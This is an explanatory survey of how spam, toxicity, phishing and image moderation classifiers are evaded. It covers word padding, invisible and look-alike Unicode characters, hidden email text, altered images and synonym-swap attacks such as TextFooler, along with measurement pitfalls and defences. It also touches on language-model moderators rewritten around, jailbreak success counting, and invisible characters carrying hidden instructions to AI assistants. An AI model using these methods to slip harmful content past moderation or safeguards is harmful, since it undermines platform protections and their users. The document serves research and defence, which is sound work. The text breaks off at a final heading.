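# How text and image classifiers are evaded by rewording and reformatting

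## Classifiers, evasion and how success is counted

A content classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, most often allowed and not allowed. Email providers use classifiers to keep spam out of inboxes, and social platforms use them to find posts that break the rules. Others flag phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords) or identify text and pictures made by AI. People who want to get content past a classifier can change the content until the classifier labels it wrongly. Researchers call this evasion when it happens while the classifier is in use and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. The change to the content is called a perturbation, and it may be a few added words, an odd spelling, a paraphrase, a crop, or a shift in pixel values too small to see.

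Nearly all of these programs compute a score that rises with the evidence that the input is bad, then compare the score with a threshold. Anything above the threshold gets the label "spam" or "not allowed", and the rest goes through. The developer trains the program to compute the score by fitting it to examples that people have already labelled. The operator sets the threshold separately.

Lowering the threshold catches more spam, including altered spam, but it also blocks more harmless items, which are called false positives. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues measured this tradeoff in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), using a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. When they treated blocking a legitimate message as ten times worse than missing a spam, their filter missed 94 spams and blocked two legitimate messages. When they treated it as a thousand times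 worse, the filter missed 165 and blocked one. Letting in 71 more spams to save one legitimate message can be sensible, because people mind losing real mail far more than deleting junk, but it also leaves room for evasion.

### A filter made of five words

The simplest kind of filter is linear: it has a list of words with a weight for each, and it adds up the weights of the words that a message contains. Suppose the list is "free" +2.0, "winner" +1.5, "meeting" −1.0, "thanks" −0.8 and "regards" −0.5, and the threshold is 1.5. A message with "free" and "winner" scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "meeting", "thanks" and "regards" at the bottom, the score drops by 2.3 to 1.2 and the message passes with its sales pitch unchanged.

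Lowering the threshold to 1.0 would catch the altered spam, but it would also block "Thanks, I am free on Tuesday", which has the same score of 1.2 (2.0 − 0.8). No threshold can separate two messages with the same score, so the operator has to change how the filter computes the score.

In a naive Bayes filter, the standard design of the early 2000s, each word's weight is the natural logarithm of how often the word appears in spam divided by how often it appears in legitimate mail. A weight of +2.0 means that the word is about 7.4 times as common in spam, and −1.0 means that it is about 2.7 times as common in legitimate mail. The filter is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each kind of mail. Three polite words therefore count in full even when they are added to the end of an advertisement.

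### What the early spam research found

Dalvi and colleagues modeled this trick as a game in which the spammer alters a message only when the gain from delivering it exceeds the cost of the changes. The costs they set allowed the spammer to add 20 words per message, and the filter that had missed 94 of the 481 spams then missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from a lexical database, the filter missed 408. They also built a filter designed to counter these changes, which missed 93 spams with added words and 164 with synonyms, but these results assume that the spammer uses exactly the strategy the filter was designed for.

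The spammer in that game had white-box access, meaning that the attacker holds the classifier's weights and can compute with them. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and gave their attacker black-box access instead, meaning that the attacker can submit inputs, called queries, and see what comes out. Some systems return a score for each query, while others return only the label. Label-only feedback is called hard-label access and gives the attacker the least information, but Lowd and Meek's attacker needed only the label.

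The five-word filter shows why. A message containing only "free" scores 2.0, not far above the threshold, so the filter blocks it. The attacker adds one candidate word at a time and sends each version to a test account. With "thanks", the score falls to 1.2 and the message arrives, so the attacker learns that the word helps without seeing the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek proved that, for linear filters with yes-or-no features, a refined version of this search always finds an evasion that changes at most twice as many words as necessary. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, half of the evasions it found were within 17% of the minimum number of changes. But the search needed a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes with a full dictionary of candidate words, and it could not start in 16% of the runs against that filter.

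In a companion study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek asked the more practical question of how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also uses a list of weights but fits them directly to the task of telling spam from legitimate mail.

| How the attacker finds the words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
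|---|---|---|
| Compares public text with public spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests words and keeps the first that help | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests words and keeps the best | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired, because spammers had done it for so long that such words had become a sign of spam. On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate, but nine well-chosen words were enough to beat it because it put very large weights on a few words. Accuracy on ordinary mail was a poor guide to how well a filter resisted deliberate evasion.

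The attacker in the table's top row never touches the filter and works from public text that resembles the filter's training data. Attackers can extend this approach with a surrogate model, which they train or download and have full access to. They prepare the evasion on the surrogate and only then send it to the real target. If it works there too, the evasion transfers, but it may well not. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added common English words to one very short spam and sent 1,000 variants at each length through two free filters of the day. With 100 added words, SpamBayes labelled 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate, while CRM114 caught every variant, even with 400 added words. One spam message is weak evidence about either filter, but the test shows how much a result can depend on the target.

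Many platforms have replaced these filters with large language models, which can also be evaded. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful Chinese posts over twelve rounds, using the moderator's verdicts as feedback. On average across seven leading models acting as moderators, 80.3% of the rewrites got through with their meaning still recognisable.

### Evasion is not poisoning

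Early writers on spam called word padding "poisoning". Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed several padding experiments under that name, although most of them did not alter the filter. Current usage distinguishes poisoning from evasion by timing. In the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025), poisoning happens during training, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, and evasion happens once the classifier is in use.

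A padded spam message can both evade a filter and corrupt its later training. If users report the message and the operator trains the next version of the filter on it, "meeting" and "thanks" look a little more like spam words, and a colleague's polite note becomes a little more likely to be blocked. In one experiment that Virus Bulletin reviewed, a filter tainted this way was biased towards the spam label and produced more false positives. But when Lowd and Meek retrained their filters on padded spam along with legitimate mail from the same period, the filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack.

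### How much the attacker may change

Adding three words is a change that anyone can see, and nobody on the receiving end minds. For years, a great deal of research on image classifiers nonetheless took it for granted that a perturbation has to be tiny. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked who would actually need that, and they graded attackers by what they must respect:

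- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker starts from a given item, and no person can tell the altered version from it.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker starts from a given item and may change it as visibly as they like, provided the content survives. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop it or put a border around it, but it has to remain that match.
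- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may present anything that a person would take for real, such as a disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alerting the guards nearby.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may build anything that carries the payload. Spam belongs here, since any message that sells the product will do, and so does malware, which only has to work.
- Unconstrained input: anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that checks its owner's face.

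"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. It granted that subtlety can help, since it gives the attacker deniability or keeps the trick working for longer, but an attacker who can't manage a subtle change will simply make a bigger one. Viewers of a pirated match want the stream to get through, so they will put up with an ugly border. The reader of a spam message has never seen the unaltered version, so they have nothing to compare it with. The evader needs a change that is content-preserving in the everyday sense, meaning that the people they want to reach still get the same message. This covers both a spammer's newly written draft and a pirate's cropped video.

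Eight years later, *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) based its study of moderation on the same observation, that the attacker has to get past the automated moderator but does not have to fool the human reader. Phishing is harder because the victim must not become suspicious, and the same goes for an AI-written essay that a student hands in as their own. Even in these cases, the change can be visible as long as it looks normal. Invisible changes, which researchers calculate from a model's gradients, are mainly useful for finding out how badly a classifier can fail.

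### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of originally caught items that the classifier lets through after they are altered. For example, if a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 harmful items, and 450 of those 900 pass after someone alters them, the attack success rate is 450 out of 900, or 50%.

Suppose people read the 450 altered items that passed and find that only 300 still carry the original message. The other 150 got past the classifier because the alteration destroyed their content, so they are useless to an evader. Under this stricter count, the success rate is 300 out of 900, or 33%. The platform's operator may instead want the total miss rate. The classifier had already missed 100 items before anything was altered, so 550 of the 1,000 now pass, or 55%. If the operator counts only harmful messages that arrive intact, the rate is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. The same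 experiment can therefore be correctly reported as 50%, 33%, 55% or 40%, depending on what is counted.

Published figures need to be broken down in the same way. In the synonym test of Dalvi and colleagues, the classifier missed 408 spams, 85% of the total, but it had missed 94 of those before any words were changed. The attack success rate is therefore 314 of the 387 spams first caught, or 81%. Their cost model also assumes that a synonym keeps the meaning. Jian and colleagues do test for meaning, and they divide by all the items rather than by those first caught. However, they use the same language model to write the rewrites and to judge their meaning. When people checked a sample, they rejected about one in six of the rewrites that the model had accepted. The model more often rejected rewrites that people could still understand, so Jian and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound.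 Yang and colleagues report two separate figures instead of a combined score. Moderation systems detected under 1% of their altered texts, while human readers recognised the harmful content in over 86%.

Whether a message passed a filter can be ambiguous. SpamBayes labels messages as spam, legitimate or unsure. When Wittel and Wu added 50 common words to their message, the filter labelled 16 of the 1,000 variants as spam, 984 as unsure and none as legitimate. The evasion rate is either 98% or zero, depending on what the mail program does with unsure messages.

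The number of attempts matters at least as much. The clearest work on this concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to do what it would normally refuse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that there too the success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of tries that succeed. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 tries per request and the other scored 31% with one try.

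A filter with fixed weights gives the same message the same score every time, so trying again helps only if the attacker changes the message. The results for variants of one message are far from independent. Even so, a success rate "within 100 queries" measures something different from a success rate for a single try.

Chouldechova and colleagues also show that an imperfect judge can make two systems with the same failure rate look different. In their example, each system fails exactly half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on both estimates failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. A judge of whether a rewrite "keeps its meaning" can go wrong in the same way.

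An attack success rate should be reported with the classifier's false positive rate, because a classifier that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Lowd and Meek set their filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a rate they attributed partly to users mislabelling messages. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters became easier to evade.

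## Altered characters, spacing and layout in text

Besides padding a spam message with polite words, a spammer can alter the words that raise its score. In the five-word filter, "free" adds 2.0 to a message's score, but "fr ee" adds nothing, because the filter's list has no entry for "fr" or "ee". Anyone reading the message will still understand the offer.

### How a word falls apart

Before a classifier scores a text, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and converts each token into numbers. Many classifiers of the 2010s used whole words as tokens and replaced every word that wasn't in their training data with the same "unknown" token. Large language models and most other current classifiers handle unfamiliar words much better because their tokens are pieces of words. A rare word such as "microlending" can be split into "micro" and "lending". A word with altered characters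 is also split into pieces, but those pieces may have little to do with its meaning.

Here is what can happen to the harmless word "funding". The exact pieces vary from one tokeniser to another.

| Change | What the reader sees | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | funding | funding |
| Two letters swapped | fudning | fud, ning |
| Space added | fun ding | fun, ding |
| Invisible character added after "fun" | funding | fun, a rare symbol, ding |
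| The "i" replaced by its Cyrillic twin | funding | fund, a Cyrillic letter, ng |

During training, a spam filter may process "funding" in thousands of messages and learn how often it appears in loan scams. It has rarely processed "fun" followed by "ding", and what it has learned about "fun" comes from messages on other subjects. A human reader stumbles briefly over two of the altered versions and notices nothing odd about the other two.

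*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) traced the problem to language models representing characters as arbitrary symbols, with no built-in information about which ones look alike. In its experiments, look-alike characters sharply reduced the models' performance but had little or no effect on people. An attacker can swap them in without knowing grammar or vocabulary, so the method carries over easily to other languages. Users of Chinese platforms also swap characters for others that sound the same, which changes the tokens in the same way.

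### Misspellings and moved spaces

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested altered spelling and spacing on Perspective, a tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. They took nine insulting sentences from the tool's demonstration page, with scores of 79% to 91%. When they misspelled the abusive words, or put a dot or spaces between the letters, the scores fell to between 2% and 20%.

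The team tested only nine sentences and picked changes that worked. Random misspellings were less effective, partly because Perspective gave most words it did not know a middling score of 34%. But a change that disguised an insult in one sentence usually disguised it in others too, so an attacker could build a dictionary of working spellings. Perspective also made the opposite mistake: when the team inserted "not", as in "They are not stupid", the sentences still scored 65% to 84%. A tool that relies this heavily on single words will miss disguised insults and flag harmless sentences that contain insulting words.

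A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, ran a larger comparison of seven hate-speech classifiers from published research. Five split text into words, and the other two split it into short runs of characters. A misspelling disrupts character runs much less, because "funding" and "fudning" are different words but share "fu", "in", "ng" and "ing". The scores below are F1 scores, which range up to 1 and combine the share of hate speech that a classifier catches with the share of the texts it flags that are hate speech.

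| Change to the hateful posts | Five word-based classifiers | Two character-based classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43–0.76 | 0.75 |
| Two letters swapped | 0.23–0.40 | 0.55–0.60 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.00–0.19 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Space added inside words | 0.04–0.43 | 0.75 |
| All spaces removed | 0.00–0.01 | 0.54–0.56 |

Removing the spaces is so effective because a word-based classifier then treats the entire post as one unknown word. Adversarial training (training on altered posts with their correct labels) undid most of the damage from digits. It did not help the word-based classifiers when the spaces were removed, since each new post was still an unknown word.

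By then Google had updated Perspective, and Hosseini's altered sentences no longer evaded it, scoring between 38% and 94% when Gröndahl and colleagues retested them. They then removed all the spaces and added the word "love" at the end. All nine sentences dropped to 37% or less, which Perspective labelled "unlikely to be considered toxic".

### Characters that nobody can see

Unicode, the standard that gives every character in the world's scripts its own number, allows subtler changes. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same on screen but have different numbers, and some characters have a number but no visible shape. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), whose title contains 1,000 invisible characters, sorts the possible changes into four kinds: invisible characters, look-alikes, control characters that reverse the order in which text appears, and backspaces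 that delete a character from the display but not from the data.

An automated search placed the characters where they did the most damage. The toxicity score for "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2% with no visible change to the sentence. Across eight models for toxicity detection, translation and other language tasks, a single character could noticeably hurt performance, and three were enough to break most of the models. Every system tested, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft, was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of attack.

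Scammers were already using some of these tricks. Boucher and colleagues mention a 2018 discussion among the developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin about invisible characters in extortion emails. *Fall of Giants* (2021) recounts that in late 2018 phishers put these characters inside malicious links to get past Microsoft Office 365's defences.

The language models in those studies are now several years old, but the weakness persists. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent text messages to phones running three spam-filtering apps. They used a new SIM card with no history, so the apps could judge only the content. The apps caught between 78.5% and 89.6% of the unaltered spam, but only between 40% and 46% when the messages contained invisible or look-alike characters. Putting an ordinary visible space inside a keyword was almost as effective, lowering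 detection to between 47% and 55%.

Salman and colleagues also tested whether the altered messages would arrive intact. They sent ten of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone, over both SMS and its successor, RCS. Invisible characters and look-alikes arrived unchanged, but the characters that reverse the order of text broke while the sender's app was composing the message. A spammer sending from that phone could not have used the reversal trick, though it works in a laboratory, where researchers feed text straight to a model.

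How much invisible or look-alike characters reduce detection depends heavily on the tokeniser. Among the downloadable spam detectors in the same study, one built on the language model DistilBERT caught 91.3% of messages with invisible characters but only 31.9% of those with look-alikes. Another, built on RoBERTa, caught 17.6% of each. The likely reason is that the standard tokeniser for the BERT family removes most non-printing characters before splitting the text, while RoBERTa's keeps them.

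In the largest documented phishing campaign of this kind, senders put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" in emails offering business loans (Microsoft, 2026). The character comes from a nearly forgotten part of Unicode that became well known in 2025, when security researchers showed that it could carry hidden instructions to AI assistants. Microsoft's detection rule for the character matched about 21,000 emails on February 8, 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily matches peaked at 2.37 million later that month. The senders largely stopped using the character in mid-May, but the wider campaign continued.

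The trick probably gained the senders little against Microsoft's own filters. By the company's count, over 99% of the messages triggered defences that did not depend on spotting the character, such as checks on links and the sender's reputation. The trick can also backfire, because the character is so rare in normal mail that its presence is a strong sign of abuse. The character does have one common legitimate use, in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Microsoft discovered this when the first version of its rule kept catching emails that contained those emojis.

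### Text that only the filter reads

An email's code, like a web page's, can contain text that the mail program never displays. A spammer can therefore add polite words that lower a filter's score without the recipient seeing them. Security firms call this "text salting". In January 2025, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, reported a rise in the technique.

Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which covers March 2024 to July 2025, describes several uses of hidden text. Senders put random letters inside brand names so that a filter will not connect the email with the company it imitates. In one English phishing email, hidden French words interfered with language detection, which matters if a filter applies different rules to different languages. Cisco Talos also gave the full code of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, and asked what the message was for. The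 model correctly answered that it requested an action. After the researchers hid extra text in the code, the model answered that the email was about scheduling a meeting. This test covered only one email and one small model, but any classifier that receives the raw code has the same problem, because its input includes the hidden words.

*Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), from the email security company Barracuda, counted more than a million phishing emails with hidden text between April and July 2026, all promising gift cards or expiring reward points from retailers. The hidden text included stories and project notes, full of words like "puppy" and "training", and Barracuda points out that AI can write a new passage for every email at almost no cost. The senders hid each passage in several ways at once, so that a filter that undid one would still miss it. The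 count includes only emails that Barracuda detected, so it shows how common the technique is but not how often it succeeds.

### Text inside pictures

The sender can also put the message in a picture, which people can read but which gives a text filter only pixels. Spammers did this in bulk in the mid-2000s. Filter developers added optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text back into text, and spammers then tilted, speckled and distorted the letters to evade it.

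Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, studied how social media users alter toxic images. They collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and the Chinese platforms Weibo and Tieba, and three people labelled each one. Only 240 were both toxic and deliberately altered. The team used these to write 21 rules for altering pictures of text, which make up a test suite called OASIS. Five rules change the characters, for instance their font or colour. Seven change the layout, for example by running the text from right to left, and nine change the finished picture. Seven of the 21 rules rest on a single image each, so the evidence for them is thin.

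The team then took abusive posts, spam and pornographic text in English and Chinese, discarded whatever a service did not already flag, and turned the rest into altered images. They tested the March 2023 versions of five companies' image moderation services. Because each service had flagged the original text, its error rate on the altered images is an attack success rate. The table gives this rate for abusive text under the six changes that real users made most often.

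| Change | Share of the 240 real images | Google | Microsoft | Alibaba | Baidu | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribbling over the text | 46.3% | 6% | 18% | 34% | 34% | 12% |
| Right-to-left text | 14.9% | 8% | 4% | 48% | 22% | 26% |
| Blurring | 14.6% | 90% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotation | 7.9% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 100% | 18% |
| Mirroring | 7.5% | 100% | 86% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
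| Harmless pictures alongside | 5.4% | 100% | 0% | 72% | 10% | 6% |

Wang and colleagues report that OASIS reaches error rates of up to 100% on every service. But scribbling, by far the most popular method among real users, was one of the least effective. Either those users did not know what worked, or their scribbles were heavier than the ones in the test. The results also vary widely between services. Rotating the image always evaded Baidu but never Google, while placing harmless images alongside it always evaded Google but never Microsoft. Blurring and mirroring worked on nearly every service, although a reader has to flip mirrored text back to read it comfortably.

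Twenty crowd workers rated 210 of the altered pictures, giving average scores of 4.46 out of 5 for still being toxic and 4.05 for looking like something a real user would post. As a control, the team ran 150 harmful images from the internet through the five services, which caught 97.8% on average.

Retraining greatly reduced errors in a laboratory test. The team could not retrain the commercial services, so they used a research system that reads text with OCR software and classifies it with a language model. They retrained both parts on 1,000 altered pictures that had fooled the system. Error rates had ranged from 44% to 100%, depending on the change, and fell to between 4% and 36%, with mirrored text still the hardest. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed about the same. However, the test used the same rules for altering text as the retraining, so it is unclear how the system would handle a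 new kind of change.

Platforms have begun to use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and do not need separate OCR software. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests these models on CamHarmTI, a set of over 4,500 posts. Each post has a sentence with one key word missing, and the word is hidden in the picture. Real objects such as seashells may spell it out, the figures and shadows of a whole scene may form it, or slight changes in brightness may trace its letters.

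All 12 models did much worse than people. ChatGPT-4o read the word every time when it appeared in plain black on white, and 90.6% of the time when objects spelled it. When the scene as a whole formed the word, it read the word 0.3% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 2.1%, but in the results that figure is for LLaVA-1.5-7B and is the highest of the 12.) Four people who knew that each picture contained a word found it in about 96% of those scenes.

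The gap is real, but the study makes it look wider than it is. Li and colleagues selected their pictures partly by how well the word escaped OCR software at full size, so the low scores are partly a result of that choice. Some of the audience will also miss the message. When 114 people judged a few posts without knowing about the hidden words, they recognised between 64% and 89% of the posts as harmful, depending on the type of picture and the screen.

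The weakness also seems fixable. Retraining the visual part of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 500 posts of each type raised its score on the whole-scene words from 0.5% to 89.3%. Shrinking the picture before the model processed it also helped, much as stepping back from a mosaic helps a person see the whole image.

### Cleaning the text first, and what it costs

The simplest defence against altered characters is to undo the changes before the classifier runs, which is called normalising the text. A program can delete invisible characters, replace look-alikes with the standard letter, turn digits back into letters and correct the spelling. The Unicode Consortium has already done much of the work for look-alikes by publishing tables of easily confused characters, as *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes.

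Adversarial training can't fully replace this step. Salman and colleagues trained a model on inserted letters and invisible characters. It caught at least 96% of messages with other changes to letters, spaces or words, but only 79.7% of those with look-alikes. A version also trained on look-alikes caught 99.5%.

Normalisation gets harder when users write in many languages. Persian spelling depends on a common invisible character that stops adjacent letters from joining. Arabic and Hebrew sometimes need characters that control the direction of text, and another invisible character holds many emojis together. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with its Latin twin would turn the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop".

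A more careful program replaces look-alike characters only in words that mix alphabets, but then it misses an English word written entirely in Cyrillic letters. Hosseini and colleagues warned that spelling correction could cause more false positives, and names, dialect and slang are likely sources. In tests by Gröndahl and colleagues, a spell-checker raised one word-based classifier's score from 0.40 to 0.67, close to its original 0.70, but raised another's only from 0.23 to 0.43, well below its original 0.69.

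Normalisation also doesn't remove hidden paragraphs, because they consist of ordinary letters. A filter can instead render the email as the recipient would see it and read the text from a screenshot with OCR. Microsoft uses this method, which deals with both hidden text and invisible characters. But it takes more computing power than reading the code, and the OCR software has to handle every script that users write in. It also has the weaknesses that OASIS exposed, because blurred text in an image stays blurred in the screenshot. An email may also have more than one rendering, since many legitimate emails contain separate layouts for phones and computers and display whichever one fits.

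Barracuda recommends comparing an email's code with its visible message and treating hidden content as evidence of evasion. This works only if the filter allows for hidden content in legitimate emails. Marketing emails often contain spare layouts, invisible tracking images and preview text that appears only in the inbox list, and a filter that treated all of these as salting would block a lot of legitimate mail.

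## Swapping words for near-synonyms

Removing look-alike letters and stray spaces doesn't change a text whose words are ordinary and correctly spelled. In the five-word filter, a spammer can replace "free" with "complimentary", which isn't on the list, and lower the message's score by 2.0 points. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 game already swapped words this way. From 2018 on, researchers wrote programs that find these swaps for much stronger classifiers. They mostly attacked classifiers that sort film and restaurant reviews into positive and negative, a task whose results any reader can check.

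### A search with four parts

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, presented a software library that reproduces 16 published attacks on text models. They described every attack as a search with four parts:

- The goal is the condition that ends the search, usually that the classifier gives a wrong label.
- The allowed changes are the edits the program may make, such as replacing a word with one from a thesaurus.
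- The constraints are tests that an altered text has to pass, such as a grammar check or a minimum similarity to the original.
- The search method decides which changes the program tries, and in what order.

A review with ten replaceable words and five candidates for each has 6^10 versions, or about 60 million, so a program can't try them all. A greedy search deals with one word at a time and keeps the best swap before moving on. A genetic search keeps a whole population of altered texts and breeds new ones from the most successful, which takes far more queries. (Because the list of swaps is finite, some defences can prove that no combination of them changes the label.)

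Splitting attacks into parts also makes them comparable. A new attack may succeed more often than an old one because its search method is better, or only because its constraints are looser.

### TextFooler, step by step

The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It needs black-box access with scores. It starts by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the score for the original label falls. For a text X with label Y, the importance of a word w is

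I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

where F_Y is the classifier's score for label Y. If deleting the word changes the label to Z, the formula also counts the rise in Z's score:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)]

In this example, which uses invented scores, a classifier gives the review "A moving story with a superb cast" a score of 0.94, above its threshold of 0.5, and labels it positive.

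| Deleted word | Score for "positive" | Label | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.42 | negative | 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.04 |
| moving | 0.71 | positive | 0.23 |
| cast | 0.90 | positive | 0.04 |
| story | 0.92 | positive | 0.02 |

TextFooler skips "a" and "with" because replacing such words tends to break the grammar. It starts with "superb" and looks up its nearest neighbours, at most 50, in a table that represents each word as a list of numbers. Those numbers have been adjusted to move synonyms closer together and opposites farther apart. The neighbours might be "splendid", "excellent", "magnificent" and "superbly".

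TextFooler rejects "superbly" because it's the wrong part of speech. For each remaining swap, a sentence encoder turns the whole sentence into a list of numbers before and after it, and TextFooler discards the swap if the two lists differ too much. The other three words pass, and the classifier scores the sentence 0.93 with "excellent", 0.88 with "magnificent" and 0.66 with "splendid". The label is still positive, so TextFooler keeps "splendid", which lowered the score most, and goes on to "moving".

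For "moving", the table lists "touching", "stirring" and "relocating". The encoder should reject "relocating", which is a synonym for a different sense of the word. After the swap to "splendid", the classifier scores the sentence 0.58 with "touching" and 0.44 with "stirring", which is below the threshold. The search ends with "A stirring story with a splendid cast", which the classifier labels negative. It took 13 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and five for the swaps. If several swaps had changed the label, TextFooler would have picked the one that kept the sentence most similar to the original.

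Jin and colleagues' main target was BERT, a 2018 language model that developers adapted to many kinds of classification. On 1,000 IMDB film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. This is an attack success rate of 85% on the reviews BERT had first labelled correctly. Much of the drop came from using the deletion step to rank which words to change. On short film reviews, accuracy fell to 11.5% with the ranking, but only to 68.3% when the program changed the same number of randomly chosen words.

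BERT's accuracy on fake news fell from 97.8% to 19.3%, but Jin and colleagues found it easy to make real articles look fake to the classifier and much harder to make fake ones look real. Someone spreading fake news needs the second kind of error, and the accuracy figure counts both.

### Letting a language model propose the swaps

A table of similar words doesn't account for the sentence a word appears in, so it may offer "broke" for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) instead takes candidates from BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks. It either replaces an important word with a blank or adds a blank next to it, then uses BERT's suggestions to fill the blank. The results usually read well, but a word can fit the blank and still mean the opposite of the original. BERT may well fill "the food was ___" with "bad" where the original had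 "good", so BAE relies on a sentence encoder to filter out such swaps.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to suggest replacement words, leaving the original word in place so that the suggestions stay closer to its meaning. For reviews, it also removes known antonyms. It changed fewer words than TextFooler and needed fewer queries.

| Texts | BERT's accuracy before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed (TextFooler, BERT-Attack) | Queries per text (TextFooler, BERT-Attack) |
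|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8%, 4.1% | 743, 273 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1%, 4.4% | 1,134, 454 |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0%, 15.4% | 357, 213 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7%, 1.1% | 4,403, 1,558 |

All of this is history now, but in 2020 it looked as if the best text classifiers fell to a handful of synonyms.

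### What people made of the altered texts

Jin and colleagues checked TextFooler's output with human judges. On 100 short film reviews, the judges gave the altered and original versions the same label 92% of the time and rated the two as very similar in meaning. The similarity rating is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, though, because two passages that differ in a few words are nearly always similar.

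The team that built TextAttack made the main objection, which is that these swaps don't reliably preserve meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of an earlier genetic attack, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", so the classifier's new label, negative, was arguably right.

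A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's outputs had more errors than the originals. People shown a mix of real and altered short reviews could tell which were which 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A few months earlier, *Elephant in the Room* (2020) had similarly found that most of a range of attacks fooled the classifier, but often with unnatural text that no longer matched its original label.

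Morris and colleagues then looked for constraints that agreed with human judgement. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9, and between the original and altered sentences to 0.98, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also rejected any swap that added an error the grammar checker could find. They kept the search method the same.

| Texts | Meaning preserved, 1–5 (before, after tightening) | Attack success rate against BERT (before, after tightening) |
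|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | not rated | 94.5%, 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | not rated | 95.1%, 14.8% |

(In the last two rows, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another.)

Under the tight constraints, genetic search raised the success rate on short reviews only from 10.6% to 12.0%, and it used 4,432 queries per text instead of 27. It also beat TextFooler's greedy search under the loose constraints, so TextFooler's reported lead over the older genetic attack had come from looser constraints.

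The need to keep the meaning limited the attack more than the need for correct grammar. Removing the grammar check, the least important of the three constraints, raised the success rate by at most two percentage points on any dataset, while removing the word-similarity rule raised it back to between 53% and 87%. A spammer can tolerate bad grammar but still has to keep the meaning.

Some real weaknesses remained. BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but changing "film" to "films" switched the label to positive.

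### Are they synonyms at all?

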